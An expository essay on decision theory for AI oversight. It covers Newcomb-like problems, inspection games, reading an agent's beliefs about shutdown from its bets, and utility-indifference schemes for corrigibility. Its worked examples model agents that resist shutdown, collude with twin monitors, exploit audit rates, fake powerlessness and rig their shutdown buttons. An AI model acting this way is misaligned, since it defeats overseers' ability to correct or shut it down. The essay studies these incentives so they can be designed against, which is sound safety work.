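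The gap is larger with money. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that if both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the predictor is 99% reliable, causal and evidential agents can expect $11,000. If they could bind themselves beforehand to take one box whenever they saw the million, they could expect $990,010. An updateless agent does as well without binding itself. The objection is that it turns down a certain $1,000 when it can see the million and would get it either way. Causal theorists can accept every figure about the policy and still deny that the policy gives the agent a reason to leave the $1,000 once it sees both boxes.

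The 2026 paper *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* claims that neither CDT nor EDT accurately captures the causal structure of Newcomb's problem. Causal theorists would reject this because, in their view, the important causal fact is that the boxes are already full or empty.

An overseer can also make an agent's policy matter by rewarding what the agent would do in situations that never arise. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a program that simulates the agent each time it acts, with every past reward replaced by zero. The agent receives a reward of 1 if the simulated agent takes the same action, and −1 if not. The program therefore rewards the agent for ignoring rewards. An agent that works this out and deliberately starts ignoring rewards is arguably still responding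 to them, because it will continue only while they confirm its guess.

### The theories as operations on a graph

MacDermott and colleagues show that one kind of diagram can represent all of these theories. An ordinary causal graph of the tested-copy case would have arrows from the agent's decision D and the timer to the number of paperclips U. For each variable, a "mechanised" graph adds a second variable for the mechanism that produces it. The mechanism behind D is the agent's decision rule, R. The mechanism behind the timer is the overseers' method of prediction, and an arrow runs from R to this method because their prediction depends on the agent's rule.

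With O for whatever the agent has observed, the theories maximize these quantities:

- EDT: E[U | D = d, O = o]
- CDT: E[U | do(D = d), O = o]
- FDT: E[U | do(R = r)]

The symbol "do" means setting a variable from outside, which cuts the arrows leading into it. Under EDT, learning D gives the agent evidence about R, and through R about the timer. Under CDT, setting D cuts the arrow from R, so D carries no information about the timer. Under FDT, setting R changes both the decision and the timer.

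The theories therefore differ in two ways. The first is whether the agent conditions on a variable or intervenes on it, and, if it intervenes, whether the arrows stand for physical or logical dependence. The second is whether it evaluates decisions given its observations or evaluates whole rules without them. MacDermott and colleagues combine these options into six theories and apply each to Newcomb's problem, the transparent version and a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, in which you and an opponent with identical source code each cooperate or defect. Defecting is better for you whatever your opponent does, but you both do better if you both cooperate than if you both defect.

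| | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| FDT that conditions on observations | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

Updateless CDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem when the predictor reads the agent's rule, because a different rule would have led to a different prediction. But it defects against a twin in the prisoner's dilemma, because changing how its own code compiles has no effect on how the same code compiles on another machine. This agent's behavior should therefore depend on how the overseers get their evidence. It complies if they read its own decision rule but grabs if they tested a separate copy built from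 the same code, even when the two methods are equally accurate.

FDT avoids this by counting logical dependence, but MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how an agent would learn from experiments what depends logically on its decision rule. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent should treat exact copies of itself as entirely under its "logical control", and they consider approximate copies a harder problem. Overseers will often have only an approximate copy, such as last month's version of the model or one that has since been trained further. Updateless EDT needs only ordinary probabilities, and MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT.

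Decision theories that favor complying may also favor collusion. Several safety proposals have AI agents police each other, in the hope that none will cover for the rest. But agents that cooperate with their twins in a Prisoner's Dilemma could collude against the people overseeing them. If an agent's monitor is a copy of the agent, the reasoning that makes the agent comply in a test may also lead the two not to report each other.

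### When every option looks worse than the other

CDT at least gives the tested agent a stable answer, but Gibbard and Harper, in a 1978 paper, described a case in which it doesn't. A man in Damascus meets Death, who says he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day, because Death's appointment book listed Aleppo. Suppose the man had known that the book very reliably predicts where people will be. Whichever city he planned to be in, he should expect Death there and wish to be in the other. An agent has the same difficulty if it wants to hide a file on one of two servers from an auditor who is good at guessing which one it will choose.

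Suppose the book is right nine times in ten, and the man thinks he will stay in Damascus with probability p. His probability that Death will be there is then 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p. This is 0.9 if he is sure he will stay, so he should leave, and 0.1 if he is sure he will leave, so he should stay. The two cities look equally dangerous to him only at p = 0.5.

Jeffrey introduced a test for such decisions, which he called ratifiability. In Paul Weirich and Harper's version, an option is ratifiable if it has the highest expected utility supposing that the agent takes it. Grabbing is ratifiable because, supposing that the agent grabs, early shutdown has probability 0.9, so grabbing is worth 2.2 and complying would have been worth 1.2. Complying is not ratifiable because, supposing that the agent complies, complying is worth 2.8 and grabbing would have been worth 3.8. In Damascus, neither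 city is ratifiable, but tossing a coin is, provided that Death can't predict how it will land.

Skyrms and Eells studied how an agent might reach such a balance by repeatedly revising the probabilities of its own acts as it works out their expected utilities. Frank Arntzenius and Joyce later argued that in some problems rational deliberation ends at this balance, with a probability for each option but no decision. This approach, deliberational CDT, explains why the man wavers but doesn't quite determine where he should go. He still has to go to one of the cities, and once he does he will wish he were in the other. Arntzenius thinks this regret counts against the act and Joyce thinks it doesn't. Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood reject both accounts because they think deliberation should settle on an option.

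### What a learning agent settles on

Ratifiability also helps to predict what trained agents will do. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that learn from rewards by trial and error when the environment responds to their policy as well as to their acts. In its opening example, a self-driving car that drives carefully on any particular day reduces accidents by enough to justify the delay. But if other drivers learn that these cars are always careful, the drivers start cutting in front of them.

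Bell and colleagues study agents that estimate the value of each act from experience and, over time, become ever more likely to choose the act with the highest estimate. They prove that if such an agent's policy converges, and its estimates are accurate for every act in the limit, then the limiting policy must be ratifiable in every situation the agent keeps meeting. The idea of the proof is that if some other act were better under the limiting policy, its estimate would eventually be higher and the agent would move away from that policy.

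In one version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that takes one box with probability p earns an average of 10p when it takes one box and 10p + 5 when it takes both. Taking both is better by 5 whatever p is, so the only ratifiable policy is always to take both, which earns 5 rather than the 10 the agent would earn by always taking one box.

The same thing can happen with Comply and Grab. Suppose the overseers read the agent's policy and set the timer early with probability 0.1 + 0.8g, where g is the probability that the agent grabs. Complying then earns an average of 2.8 − 1.6g, and grabbing earns 3.8 − 1.6g. Since grabbing earns 1 more at every value of g, a learner whose policy settles down must end up always grabbing. It then earns an average of 2.2, although it would earn 2.8 by always complying.

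Three features of the setting matter. First, the predictor reads the policy. Bell and colleagues note that if it instead predicts each act with fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomize unpredictably, the problem is an ordinary one for reinforcement learning. The agent would learn to comply, because complying yields 2.8 and grabbing yields 2.2. They consider their version more realistic for AI, since someone who knows a program's source code can work out how likely each act is without knowing which one the program will pick. The second feature is exploration. An agent that stops trying acts it has given up on only has to satisfy a weaker condition, which every policy without randomness meets, so it can get stuck on complying. Third, the theorems cover agents that learn the values of acts. Bell and colleagues leave policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, to later work.

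A ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds continuously to the policy, but an agent may never reach it. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is an even split. An agent that takes the act it currently values most, except when it occasionally explores, never mixes evenly and so never settles. Another common type of agent chooses acts in proportion to an exponential function of their estimated values. In experiments on an asymmetric version of the problem, this type settled if its randomness declined slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also construct a three-act problem in which it almost surely never settles, because it learns to move away from the even split when it gets close.

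If an agent's reward comes from an overseer's own estimate of how good an act was, two decision theories guide the agent, as Oesterheld (2019) observes in *Approval-Directed Agency and the Decision Theory of Newcomb-like Problems*. The agent uses one to maximize its score, and the overseer uses the other to calculate that score. An overseer who uses causal decision theory could score the same act of compliance differently from one who uses evidential decision theory.

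### When the overseer is also choosing

The overseers discussed so far respond in a fixed way. In practice, overseers have their own aims and weigh their own losses. Game theorists study such cases as inspection games. Suppose the agent gains 1 from a violation if nobody audits it and loses 3 if someone does. The overseer loses 1 by auditing, which prevents any damage from a violation, and loses 4 if a violation goes unaudited.

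| | Audit | No audit |
|---|---|---|
| Violate | agent −3, overseer −1 | agent 1, overseer −4 |
| Comply | agent 0, overseer −1 | agent 0, overseer 0 |

No pair of definite choices is stable. If the agent complies, the overseer does better not to audit. If the overseer doesn't audit, the agent does better to violate. The overseer should then audit, which makes complying better for the agent again. In the only equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing alone, both sides choose at random. If the overseer audits with probability a, the agent's expected payoff from a violation is (1 − a) − 3a = 1 − 4a, which equals the 0 it gets from complying when a is 1/4. If the agent violates with probability v, an audit prevents an average loss of 4v but lowers the overseer's payoff by 1, so the overseer is indifferent when v is 1/4. In equilibrium, the agent's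 expected payoff is 0 and the overseer's is −1.

In this equilibrium the agent is right to treat the audit rate as fixed. The two sides choose separately, so departing from its equilibrium strategy doesn't change what the overseer does. The agent would also gain nothing by departing, since violating and complying are both worth 0.

Now suppose the overseer can observe the agent's policy before deciding, perhaps by running many copies. The overseer will audit if v is above 1/4 and won't if it is below. An agent that violates just under a quarter of the time is therefore never audited and gains almost 1/4 on average. If it then treats the audit rate of zero as fixed, it will conclude that it should always violate, for a gain of 1. But the audit rate depends on the policy. The overseer will see the new policy and audit every time, and the agent will get −3.

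Observing the policy doesn't help this overseer, who loses almost 1 to violations that are too rare to be worth auditing. The overseer does much better by publicly committing to audit slightly more than a quarter of the time, whatever the agent does. A violation then has negative expected value, so the agent complies, and the overseer loses only a little over 1/4, all of it from auditing. The agent again treats the audit rate as fixed, this time because it is, and the overseer benefits. The commitment has to be credible, though, because once the agent complies, the overseer will be tempted to stop auditing.

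The kind of learning agent Bell and colleagues describe would have trouble exploiting an overseer who reads its policy. Suppose the audit rate climbs steeply but continuously from 0 to 1 as v passes 1/4. The only ratifiable policy is then the one that makes the audit rate exactly 1/4. At that rate, violating and complying are equally good, and the agent earns 0. To earn almost 1/4, it would have to forgo violations that each look profitable on their own.

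*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models oversight as a coordination problem between an AI agent and a human. At each step, the agent chooses either to play, meaning it acts on its own, or to ask, while the human simultaneously chooses either to trust the agent or to oversee it. The human can replace the agent's proposed action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the human oversees. If the agent plays, its action goes ahead.

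The paper's main theorem concerns games with a "potential", a single quantity that changes by the same amount as a player's own value whenever that player alone changes policy. Suppose a game has a potential and, apart from the potential, the human gains nothing from being asked more often. Then if the agent does at least as well by switching from asking to playing in some situation, the switch cannot leave the human worse off. The theorem does not cover the inspection game, because a game with a potential always has an equilibrium in which no player randomizes, and the inspection game has no such equilibrium.

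The simplest way to get a potential is to give both players the same reward. In a simulated grid, Overman and Bayati added an oversight layer to an agent that had been trained before there was any lava on its route. The layer had a shared penalty of 50 for unsafe moves and small penalties for asking and overseeing. A program played the human and could only replace the agent's move with a random safe one. The rate of unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, while asking and overseeing fell from about half of all steps to 28%. Overman and Bayati also trained two language models, with about 30 billion parameters each, to play the agent and the human in simulated office and household tasks. The models learned to coordinate at the risky steps. Overman and Bayati leave tests with real human overseers to future work.

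The guarantee weakens quickly as the players' interests diverge. Suppose each player's reward can differ from a shared one by up to κ at every step. When the agent gains by switching to playing, the human can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor applied to later rewards. The grid uses a γ of 0.99, which makes this limit 400κ. If κ is 0.1, the loss could reach 40, nearly as much as the penalty for an unsafe move. The paperclip-maker shares no reward with its overseers, and in this game it could avoid shutdown by never asking, without having to jam the button.

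## Moral hazard and state-dependent utility

To predict an agent's behavior, an overseer would like to know what the agent believes about its own oversight, such as how likely it thinks shutdown is. A traditional way to measure someone's beliefs, dating back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, is to watch how they bet. If you would pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that is worth $1 if it rains, you presumably think rain is about 70% likely. This method becomes unreliable whenever the bettor can affect the event, as it does for bets on one's own acts.

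The economist Jacques Drèze described this problem in 1961, in a passage that Dionne (1987) quotes in a review of Drèze's collected essays. Suppose you want to know how likely a man thinks it is that someone will steal his car this year. You offer him a million francs, to be paid either if the car is stolen or if it isn't, and let him choose which. His choice will affect how carefully he looks after the car. This is moral hazard, a term from insurance, where a homeowner insured for more than the house is worth may become careless with fire or even start one.

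As with the manager who bets on her employee's promotion, an observer can see the agent's bet but may not see how the agent influences the event. The paperclip-maker influences the event by choosing Allow or Resist, and the bets are acts in Savage's sense.

### Drèze's theory

In *Espérance morale avec risque moral* (1987), Drèze explains his theory with an archer who is about to compete at the Olympics. A coin toss will decide whether the archer gets $100,000 for winning or $100,000 for losing. If he is willing to miss on purpose, he will want someone to toss the coin before the contest, so that he knows whether to try to win or lose.

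Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann had ruled this out in 1963 with an axiom called reversal of order, which requires the agent not to care whether a coin that decides between two bets is tossed before or after the state becomes known. This is reasonable if the agent can't affect the state, because it then gains nothing from learning its bet early. Drèze weakened the axiom to require only that the agent never strictly prefer the later toss, since early information may help an agent that can influence events and can be ignored if it has no use.

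Suppose the paperclip-maker can set the probability of early shutdown anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 at no cost, and a coin toss determines whether early or late shutdown earns it one paperclip. If the coin is tossed before the agent sets the probability, the agent can choose the setting that gives it a 0.9 chance of the paperclip. If the coin is tossed afterwards, its chance is 0.5 whatever setting it chose. It would therefore give up as much as 0.4 of a paperclip to have the coin tossed first, whereas reversal of order implies it would give up nothing.

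Drèze mentions a real case where timing matters. Tax authorities choose which returns to audit after the returns come in. Telling taxpayers beforehand whether they will be audited would save work, since only those facing an audit would need to document everything, but the others would then know that nobody was going to check their returns.

Drèze added an axiom for bets that pay the same in every state. An agent that cares only about payoffs has no reason to influence the state when it holds such a bet, so it shouldn't care when a coin lands that decides between this bet and another. Together with the usual axioms of expected utility and the assumption that payoffs are worth the same in every state, these axioms imply that the value of a bet f is

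V(f) = max Σ p(s) · u(f(s))

where the maximum is over a set P of probability distributions. The agent bets as if it could bring about any distribution in P and always chose the best one for the bet it held. The weakened axiom leads to a maximum because it says that a bet averaging two others state by state is worth no more than the average of their values. A function with this property is convex, and a convex function of the kind Drèze considers is always the maximum of a set of weighted sums.

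Applied economists were already using this rule, and Drèze was surprised that they hadn't justified it. His own justification excludes agents that care about their method of influence for its own sake, for instance because it takes effort, and agents whose abilities depend on the stakes, such as a nervous archer who shoots worse when there is more to win. It also doesn't cover games against other players, where having information can do harm.

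### The same bets in Savage's framework

Baccelli studies the same formula in Savage's framework, which does not assume coins with known probabilities. A bet that pays one paperclip if shutdown is early is worth 0.9 to the paperclip-maker, because the agent will then set the probability of early shutdown to 0.9. A bet that pays one paperclip if shutdown is late is also worth 0.9, because the agent will then set the probability of early shutdown to 0.1. An observer who assumes that the agent cannot affect shutdown will conclude that it assigns probability 0.9 to early shutdown and 0.9 to late shutdown, for a total of 1.8.

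The sum gives the observer a reason to doubt the assumption, but influence isn't the only possible explanation. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a model called max-min expected utility for people who dislike betting on unknown odds. Someone who fits the model has a set of probability distributions in mind and values each bet by the worst of them:

W(f) = min Σ p(s) · u(f(s))

Drèze's formula is the mirror image of this one, with the best distribution in place of the worst.

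| | 1 on early shutdown | 1 on late shutdown | 0.5 in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No influence, believes 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Max-min, probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Influence, probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The last column is a hedge, halfway between the other two bets. The max-min agent likes hedging, but the agent with influence loses by it, because under a hedge it has no better state to make more likely. Baccelli used this difference to obtain axioms for Drèze's formula that mention only choices among bets. He took an existing set of axioms for the max-min model and reversed the one that favors hedging. But an optimist with no influence, who always assumed the best distribution in the set, would choose the same bets as the agent with influence.

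An agent that influences its own shutdown can violate P2, Savage's axiom that a preference between two acts shouldn't depend on results they share. Suppose the agent can make either early or late shutdown 90% likely, but must choose which before a fair coin lands. If the coin lands heads, bet F yields one paperclip on early shutdown and bet G yields one on late shutdown. If it lands tails, both bets yield one on early shutdown. F is worth 0.9 expected paperclips, since the agent can aim for early shutdown however the coin lands. G is worth only 0.5, since the agent would want late shutdown after heads but early shutdown after tails. If both bets instead yield one paperclip on late shutdown after tails, F falls to 0.5 and G rises to 0.9, so the preference reverses although only a shared result has changed.

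Savage's axiom P3 requires a better outcome to remain better within any event that isn't negligible. It fails only if the agent can reduce some event's probability to zero. For example, an agent that could rule out early shutdown and had a good enough payoff for late shutdown wouldn't care what it was offered for early shutdown.

The economist Peter Wakker supports Joyce's restriction on Savage's framework. In a 2010 textbook, he required that the decision-maker have no influence on the truth of events, and warned that his techniques do not apply directly when she does. Yet Baccelli's axioms, which describe such an agent's bets within the framework, rely on techniques that Wakker helped develop.

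Baccelli's result does not refute Joyce's claim about rational choice, because the description does not list Allow and Resist as options. The formula instead assumes that the agent will influence shutdown in whatever way best suits its bet.

### When a payoff is worth less after shutdown

So far, we have assumed that a paperclip is worth the same to the agent whenever shutdown comes. Utility is state-dependent if the value of a payoff depends on the state in which the agent receives it. If Drèze's archer wins, he might become a rich manufacturer of sports equipment, and an extra $100,000 might then matter less to him. Health economists similarly allow that people may value money differently when they are ill.

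Suppose first that the agent can't influence shutdown. It thinks early shutdown has probability 2/3 and late shutdown has probability 1/3, and a payoff is worth half as much to it after early shutdown as after late shutdown. A bet paying 1 on early shutdown is worth 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, and a bet paying 1 on late shutdown is worth 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. Because the agent is indifferent between the two bets, an observer who assumes utility is the same in both states will infer that the agent thinks early shutdown is 50% likely.

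Offering the agent more bets won't correct the mistake. A bet paying x on early shutdown and y on late shutdown is worth x/3 + y/3 to this agent. An agent that thought the chances were even and valued payoffs equally in both states would assign it x/2 + y/2, and so would rank all such bets the same way. Only the product of probability and utility affects choice, so any other nonzero probabilities would fit the same choices if the utilities were adjusted to compensate. Savage's theorem yields a unique probability distribution only if one assumes that a given payoff has the same utility in every state, and choices among bets can't confirm that assumption.

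In the extreme case, a payoff is worth nothing to the agent after early shutdown, so every bet on early shutdown is worthless to it, even if it is nearly certain that it will be shut down early.

### Does influence reveal beliefs?

Drèze thought that influence, which seemed to be an obstacle, could solve this problem. If the paperclip-maker can again set the probability of early shutdown anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, and payoffs are still worth half as much after early shutdown, then a bet paying 1 on early shutdown is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and a bet paying 1 on late shutdown is worth 0.9. These values don't show whether the agent cares less about payoffs after early shutdown, or cares equally about payoffs in both cases but can raise the chance of early shutdown only to 0.45.

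Other bets do show this. The value of a bet paying x on early shutdown and y on late shutdown is the larger of

0.45x + 0.1y and 0.05x + 0.9y

where the first sum applies if the agent aims for early shutdown and the second if it aims for late shutdown. Each coefficient is a probability times a utility. Let a payoff of 1 have utility k after early shutdown and m after late shutdown. Dividing by these utilities should recover the probabilities, which must sum to 1 in both cases:

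0.45/k + 0.1/m = 1

0.05/k + 0.9/m = 1

The only solution is k = 0.5 and m = 1. If the probabilities were fixed, there would be only one equation, and many pairs of utilities would satisfy it.

Drèze can find the same utilities by asking when the agent wants a coin flipped. A bet paying 2 on early shutdown and 1 on late shutdown is worth 1 to this agent whatever it does about shutdown, so it doesn't care when a coin is flipped to decide between this bet and any other. An observer who finds a bet with this property can infer that payoffs are worth half as much after early shutdown as after late shutdown.

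Baccelli (2019) proves a general version of the result in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*. The agent's choices identify its probabilities if it can bring about as many linearly independent distributions as there are states, meaning that none of these distributions is a weighted sum of the others. He assumes that a payoff's value may depend on the state but not on which bet the agent holds. The paperclip-maker meets the independence condition because there are two states and it can bring about (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1).

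Drèze believed that this condition amounts to being able to influence the probability of every state, but Baccelli gives a counterexample with three states. Suppose an overseer may leave the agent alone, retrain it or shut it down. The agent can change the chance of being left alone, but it believes that retraining and shutdown are always equally likely, so it can influence all three probabilities. If it gives retraining and shutdown a probability of 0.3 each, its bets would be the same if it gave retraining 0.15 and shutdown 0.45, with payoffs worth twice as much after retraining and two-thirds as much after shutdown. This is because each probability multiplied by the change in payoff value is still 0.3. A similar adjustment works for every other distribution the agent can bring about.

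The disagreement is therefore partly about how much influence is enough. In their survey, Drèze and Rustichini (2000) accept that identification is only partial when the set of distributions is not "full-dimensional". Drèze also held that beliefs can be identified only if the agent has influence. Baccelli rejects this too, because choices can identify a max-min agent's set of distributions even when the agent has no influence.

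Baccelli's other objection is that, even when the method works, it finds the wrong beliefs. The observer learns that the paperclip-maker thinks it can make the probability of early shutdown as high as 0.9 or as low as 0.1, but not how likely it thinks early shutdown would be if it didn't intervene, which could be anything in that range. This is a serious problem for an economist who hoped to use a manager's forecast. An overseer may be more interested in the range, because it measures how much power the agent thinks it has over its own shutdown.

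### Karni's observable actions

The economist Edi Karni makes the problem easier by letting the observer see what the agent does to influence events. In *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Representation of Beliefs* (2007), the agent chooses an action and a bet together, as someone might take up a diet and buy life insurance. Each action has its own probability distribution over what Karni calls effects, which are like states except that the agent can make them more or less likely.

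This would give an overseer the figure that Baccelli's observer lacks, since the distribution that goes with Allow gives the chance of shutdown if the agent doesn't resist. But choices of actions and bets still aren't enough to separate probabilities from utilities. Karni's solution is to observe how the agent's choices change when it receives new information. If an observer attributes the wrong probabilities to an agent and adjusts the utilities to compensate, his description will fit all the agent's choices before the news arrives. Afterwards, it will still correctly predict which bets the agent prefers given any one action, but it can be wrong about which action the agent prefers, because the news upsets the compensation by different amounts for different actions. With a rich enough variety of possible news, only one set of probabilities fits the agent's choices.

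Karni uses an example to show how costly a mistake can be. A boat owner wants his skipper to train hard for a race against two other boats. The owner believes that hard training raises the chance of winning from 0.25 to 0.67, and assumes that the skipper agrees. The skipper actually thinks it raises the chance from 0.07 to 0.3, but money is worth four times as much to him after a win as after second place. The owner's mistakes cancel out, so the skipper trains hard under the owner's contract.

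Then one of the other boats withdraws. The owner correctly updates his mistaken initial probabilities and offers a new contract, paying 143.69 for first place and 137.31 for second. He expects the skipper to keep training hard. But the skipper believed that hard training would mostly turn last places into wins, and nobody can now finish third. His expected utility is 16.59 if he trains lightly and 16.47 if he trains hard, so he accepts the contract and trains lightly.

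### Reading an agent's beliefs about shutdown

Drèze, Karni and Baccelli write about people, so applying their results to an overseer and an AI agent is an inference. The boat owner's mistake applies most directly. An overseer could have a model that predicted all of an agent's choices but was wrong about the reasons for them. The model might fail when circumstances changed, for instance when the agent learned that a monitor was out of service.

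Testing an agent with small bets could also mislead. Baccelli notes that when exerting influence reduces the agent's payoff, the agent can violate another of Savage's axioms, P4, which requires that the size of the prize not affect which event an agent prefers to bet on. Resist reduces the payoff by one paperclip. Suppose only the bet is at stake, and early shutdown has probability 0.9 under Allow and 0.1 under Resist. A bet of one paperclip on late shutdown is worth 0.1 if the agent allows shutdown and 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 if it resists, so it allows shutdown. A bet of one paperclip on early shutdown is worth 0.9, also by allowing shutdown. The two values sum to 1, as they would for an agent with no influence.

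With ten paperclips at stake, a bet on late shutdown is worth 1 if the agent allows shutdown and 9 − 1 = 8 if it resists, so it now resists. A bet on early shutdown is worth 9. Per paperclip staked, the values are 0.8 and 0.9, which sum to 1.7. The larger bets expose the agent's influence by giving it a reason to resist, as does any bet of more than 1.25 paperclips on late shutdown.

An agent may also realize that the overseer is using the agent's bets to learn about it, and could then accept a worse bet to look powerless. Drèze's theory excludes games against other players, but the overseer is such a player because it will act on what it learns. The theory assumes that a bet matters to the agent only for its payoff, while this agent would also care what the bet revealed.

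The alternative is to ask the agent. Where observed choices are not enough, Drèze and Rustichini suggest using hypothetical preferences, found by asking people how they would choose if the probabilities were given. Dionne reports that Drèze himself preferred real choices to verbal answers about imaginary situations. A language model can easily answer thousands of such questions, but an overseer who suspects it of wanting to avoid shutdown would have to decide whether to believe the answers.

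## Compensating the agent so that correction costs it nothing

An overseer who can't find out what an agent believes about its own shutdown could try to make those beliefs irrelevant. If the agent expects to do equally well whether or not its overseers shut it down, it has no reason to give anything up for a better chance of survival, however much influence it thinks it has. Utility indifference designs aim to create this expectation by adding a compensating term to the agent's utility function.

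### Deriving the compensating term

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first hint of defection. An AI that wants to survive must deal with the detonator or the person before it defects. An AI that values being blown up as highly as a successful defection can skip that step, and since simpler plans fail less often, it will probably leave the explosives alone.

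Armstrong wanted to produce this indifference without having to understand the AI's goals. He made the explosion depend on a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, where a result of 1 almost always sets off the explosives. He then changed the AI's utility function u only in worlds where the result is 1:

v(world) = u(world) − U₁ + U₀

Here U₁ and U₀ are the average utilities of worlds with results 1 and 0 that share the same history up to the measurement. The correction gives the two groups the same average utility. Armstrong preferred a quantum measurement because its probability doesn't change. If the AI worked out beforehand that a result of 0 was impossible, U₀ would be an average over worlds that can't occur, so calculating it would mean dividing zero by zero.

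Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) prove in *Corrigibility* that giving the agent a fixed reward for being shut down, though it might seem easier, can fail. If the reward is too low, the agent will spend resources to stop people from pressing its shutdown button, and if it is too high, the agent will spend resources to make them press it, perhaps by doing something alarming.

Suppose the paperclip-maker gets a bonus of b paperclips for early shutdown. Allow is then worth 1.2 + 0.9b and Resist 1.8 + 0.1b, so the agent prefers Allow to Resist if b is above 0.75. Suppose it also has a third act, Provoke, which gives up the first paperclip and makes early shutdown certain. Provoke is worth b, which beats Allow if b is above 12, so the agent chooses Allow for any bonus between 0.75 and 12. But if resisting and provoking each give up only a hundredth of a paperclip, the bonus has to lie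 between 1.9875 and 2.1. The right bonus also depends on how much the agent expects to make later. A bonus of 2 matches what it would make in its second period, but if its machinery broke and the second period became worthless, it would want its overseers to shut it down.

Soares and colleagues therefore let the compensation depend on the act. Call the agent's ordinary utility U_N and the utility that governs it after a press U_S. They choose the compensation f(A) so that, for every act A,

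E[U_N | no press, A] = E[U_S + f(A) | press, A]

which gives

f(A) = E[U_N | no press, A] − E[U_S | press, A]

The first term pays the agent what it would have expected without a press, and the second takes away whatever it expects to get after one. If a press has probability p given A, the total is

p · E[U_S + f(A) | press, A] + (1 − p) · E[U_N | no press, A] = E[U_N | no press, A]

and p has dropped out.

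For the paperclip-maker, U_S is the number of paperclips it has made by the time it stops. The compensation is 3 − 1 = 2 for Allow and 2 − 0 = 2 for Resist. Allow is now worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) + 0.1 × 3 = 3, and Resist is worth 0.1 × (0 + 2) + 0.9 × 2 = 2, so the agent allows shutdown.

The gain from making early shutdown less likely is now 0.8 × 2 − 0.8 × 2 = 0, so Allow leads by 1, as it did when early shutdown had the same probability under both acts. The agent still knows that it can influence its shutdown, but it has nothing to gain by doing so. f(A) doesn't depend on what the agent does after a press, so it can't distort that choice. An agent that sees the button pressed maximizes U_S, which the designers have chosen so that shutting down is best.

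### Managing the news

The formula credits the agent with the value it would expect given that nobody presses the button. The agent can raise this figure without improving anything. Suppose its plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0. The agent can do nothing (Watch), which leaves the button independent of the result, or spend 1 on a device that presses the button exactly when the plan is worth 0 (Rig).

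| | Plan succeeds | Plan fails | Average given no press | Average with the press removed by intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Rig | 9 | −1 | 9 | 4 |

Under Rig, the button stays unpressed only if the plan succeeds, so the average given no press is 9. If the plan fails, the button is pressed and the agent gets 9 in compensation. The agent will therefore accept some loss to have itself shut down whenever things go badly. Soares and colleagues use a different example, with a coin toss and a mechanical arm that the agent can use without loss. They point out that an agent that couldn't reach its button might commit itself to destructive acts after every disappointment, so that its overseers would press it. If the overseers tended to press the button after news the agent considered very good, the agent would have a reason to change that tendency.

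Soares and colleagues compare this to evidential decision theory, which Lewis criticized in 1981 for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". Under Rig, the absence of a press is evidence of success but doesn't cause it. Making the agent a causal decision theorist would not help, because the mistake is in its utility function. If that function contains this conditional expectation, a causal agent that correctly predicts the effects of both acts will still choose Rig.

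### Removing the press by intervention

Soares and colleagues suggested that some form of counterfactual reasoning might solve the problem. In the notation of causal graphs, this means replacing E[U_N | no press, A] with E[U_N | do(no press), A]. The calculation then assumes that an outside intervention keeps the button from being pressed, so the plan is as likely to fail as before. Watch is worth 5 and Rig 4, so the agent leaves the button alone. The paperclip-maker's scores stay at 3 and 2, because the timing of its shutdown is not evidence about anything else it cares about.

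The online note *indifference utility functions* describes how to do this with ordinary conditional probabilities. The designers give every press a small chance of having no effect, and base the compensation on what the agent would expect after a press that failed this way. Under Rig, a press means that the plan has failed, so the agent gets only −1 after it, and Rig averages 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4. Armstrong's original formula has a similar safeguard because it compares only worlds with the same history up to the chance event.

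The position in which the intervention holds the button matters. The post *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* considers an agent that compares its options with the button held wherever its actual choice puts it. In an example with four actions, each action puts the button in a position where another action would have been better. Only a random mixture of two actions is stable, much as in Death in Damascus. Always holding the button up avoids this instability.

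*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies the same idea to rewards. It calls an event "unriggable" if its expected probability is the same whatever policy the agent follows, which is act-state independence applied to policies. Its example is a robot that is meant to give wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves alcohol. The robot earns 1 for serving someone with a wristband, loses 1 for serving someone without, and loses 1 each time it asks for ID. People look their age two times in three. A human checks one attendee in a hundred, corrects any mistake and deducts 1 from the robot's reward for it. The robot earns about 0.50 per attendee if it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, and 0.99 if it gives them to everyone.

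One remedy is to reward the robot according to whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked every ID. The robot's actual conduct can't change that, so it has no reason to hand out extra wristbands. This resembles Savage's remedy of redescribing the states, except that the designer builds the redescription into the reward. But as Armstrong and O'Rourke say, the method is unsuitable when people want to use the event to control the agent. An overseer wants her actual button press to count, whatever she would have done if the agent had followed some default policy.

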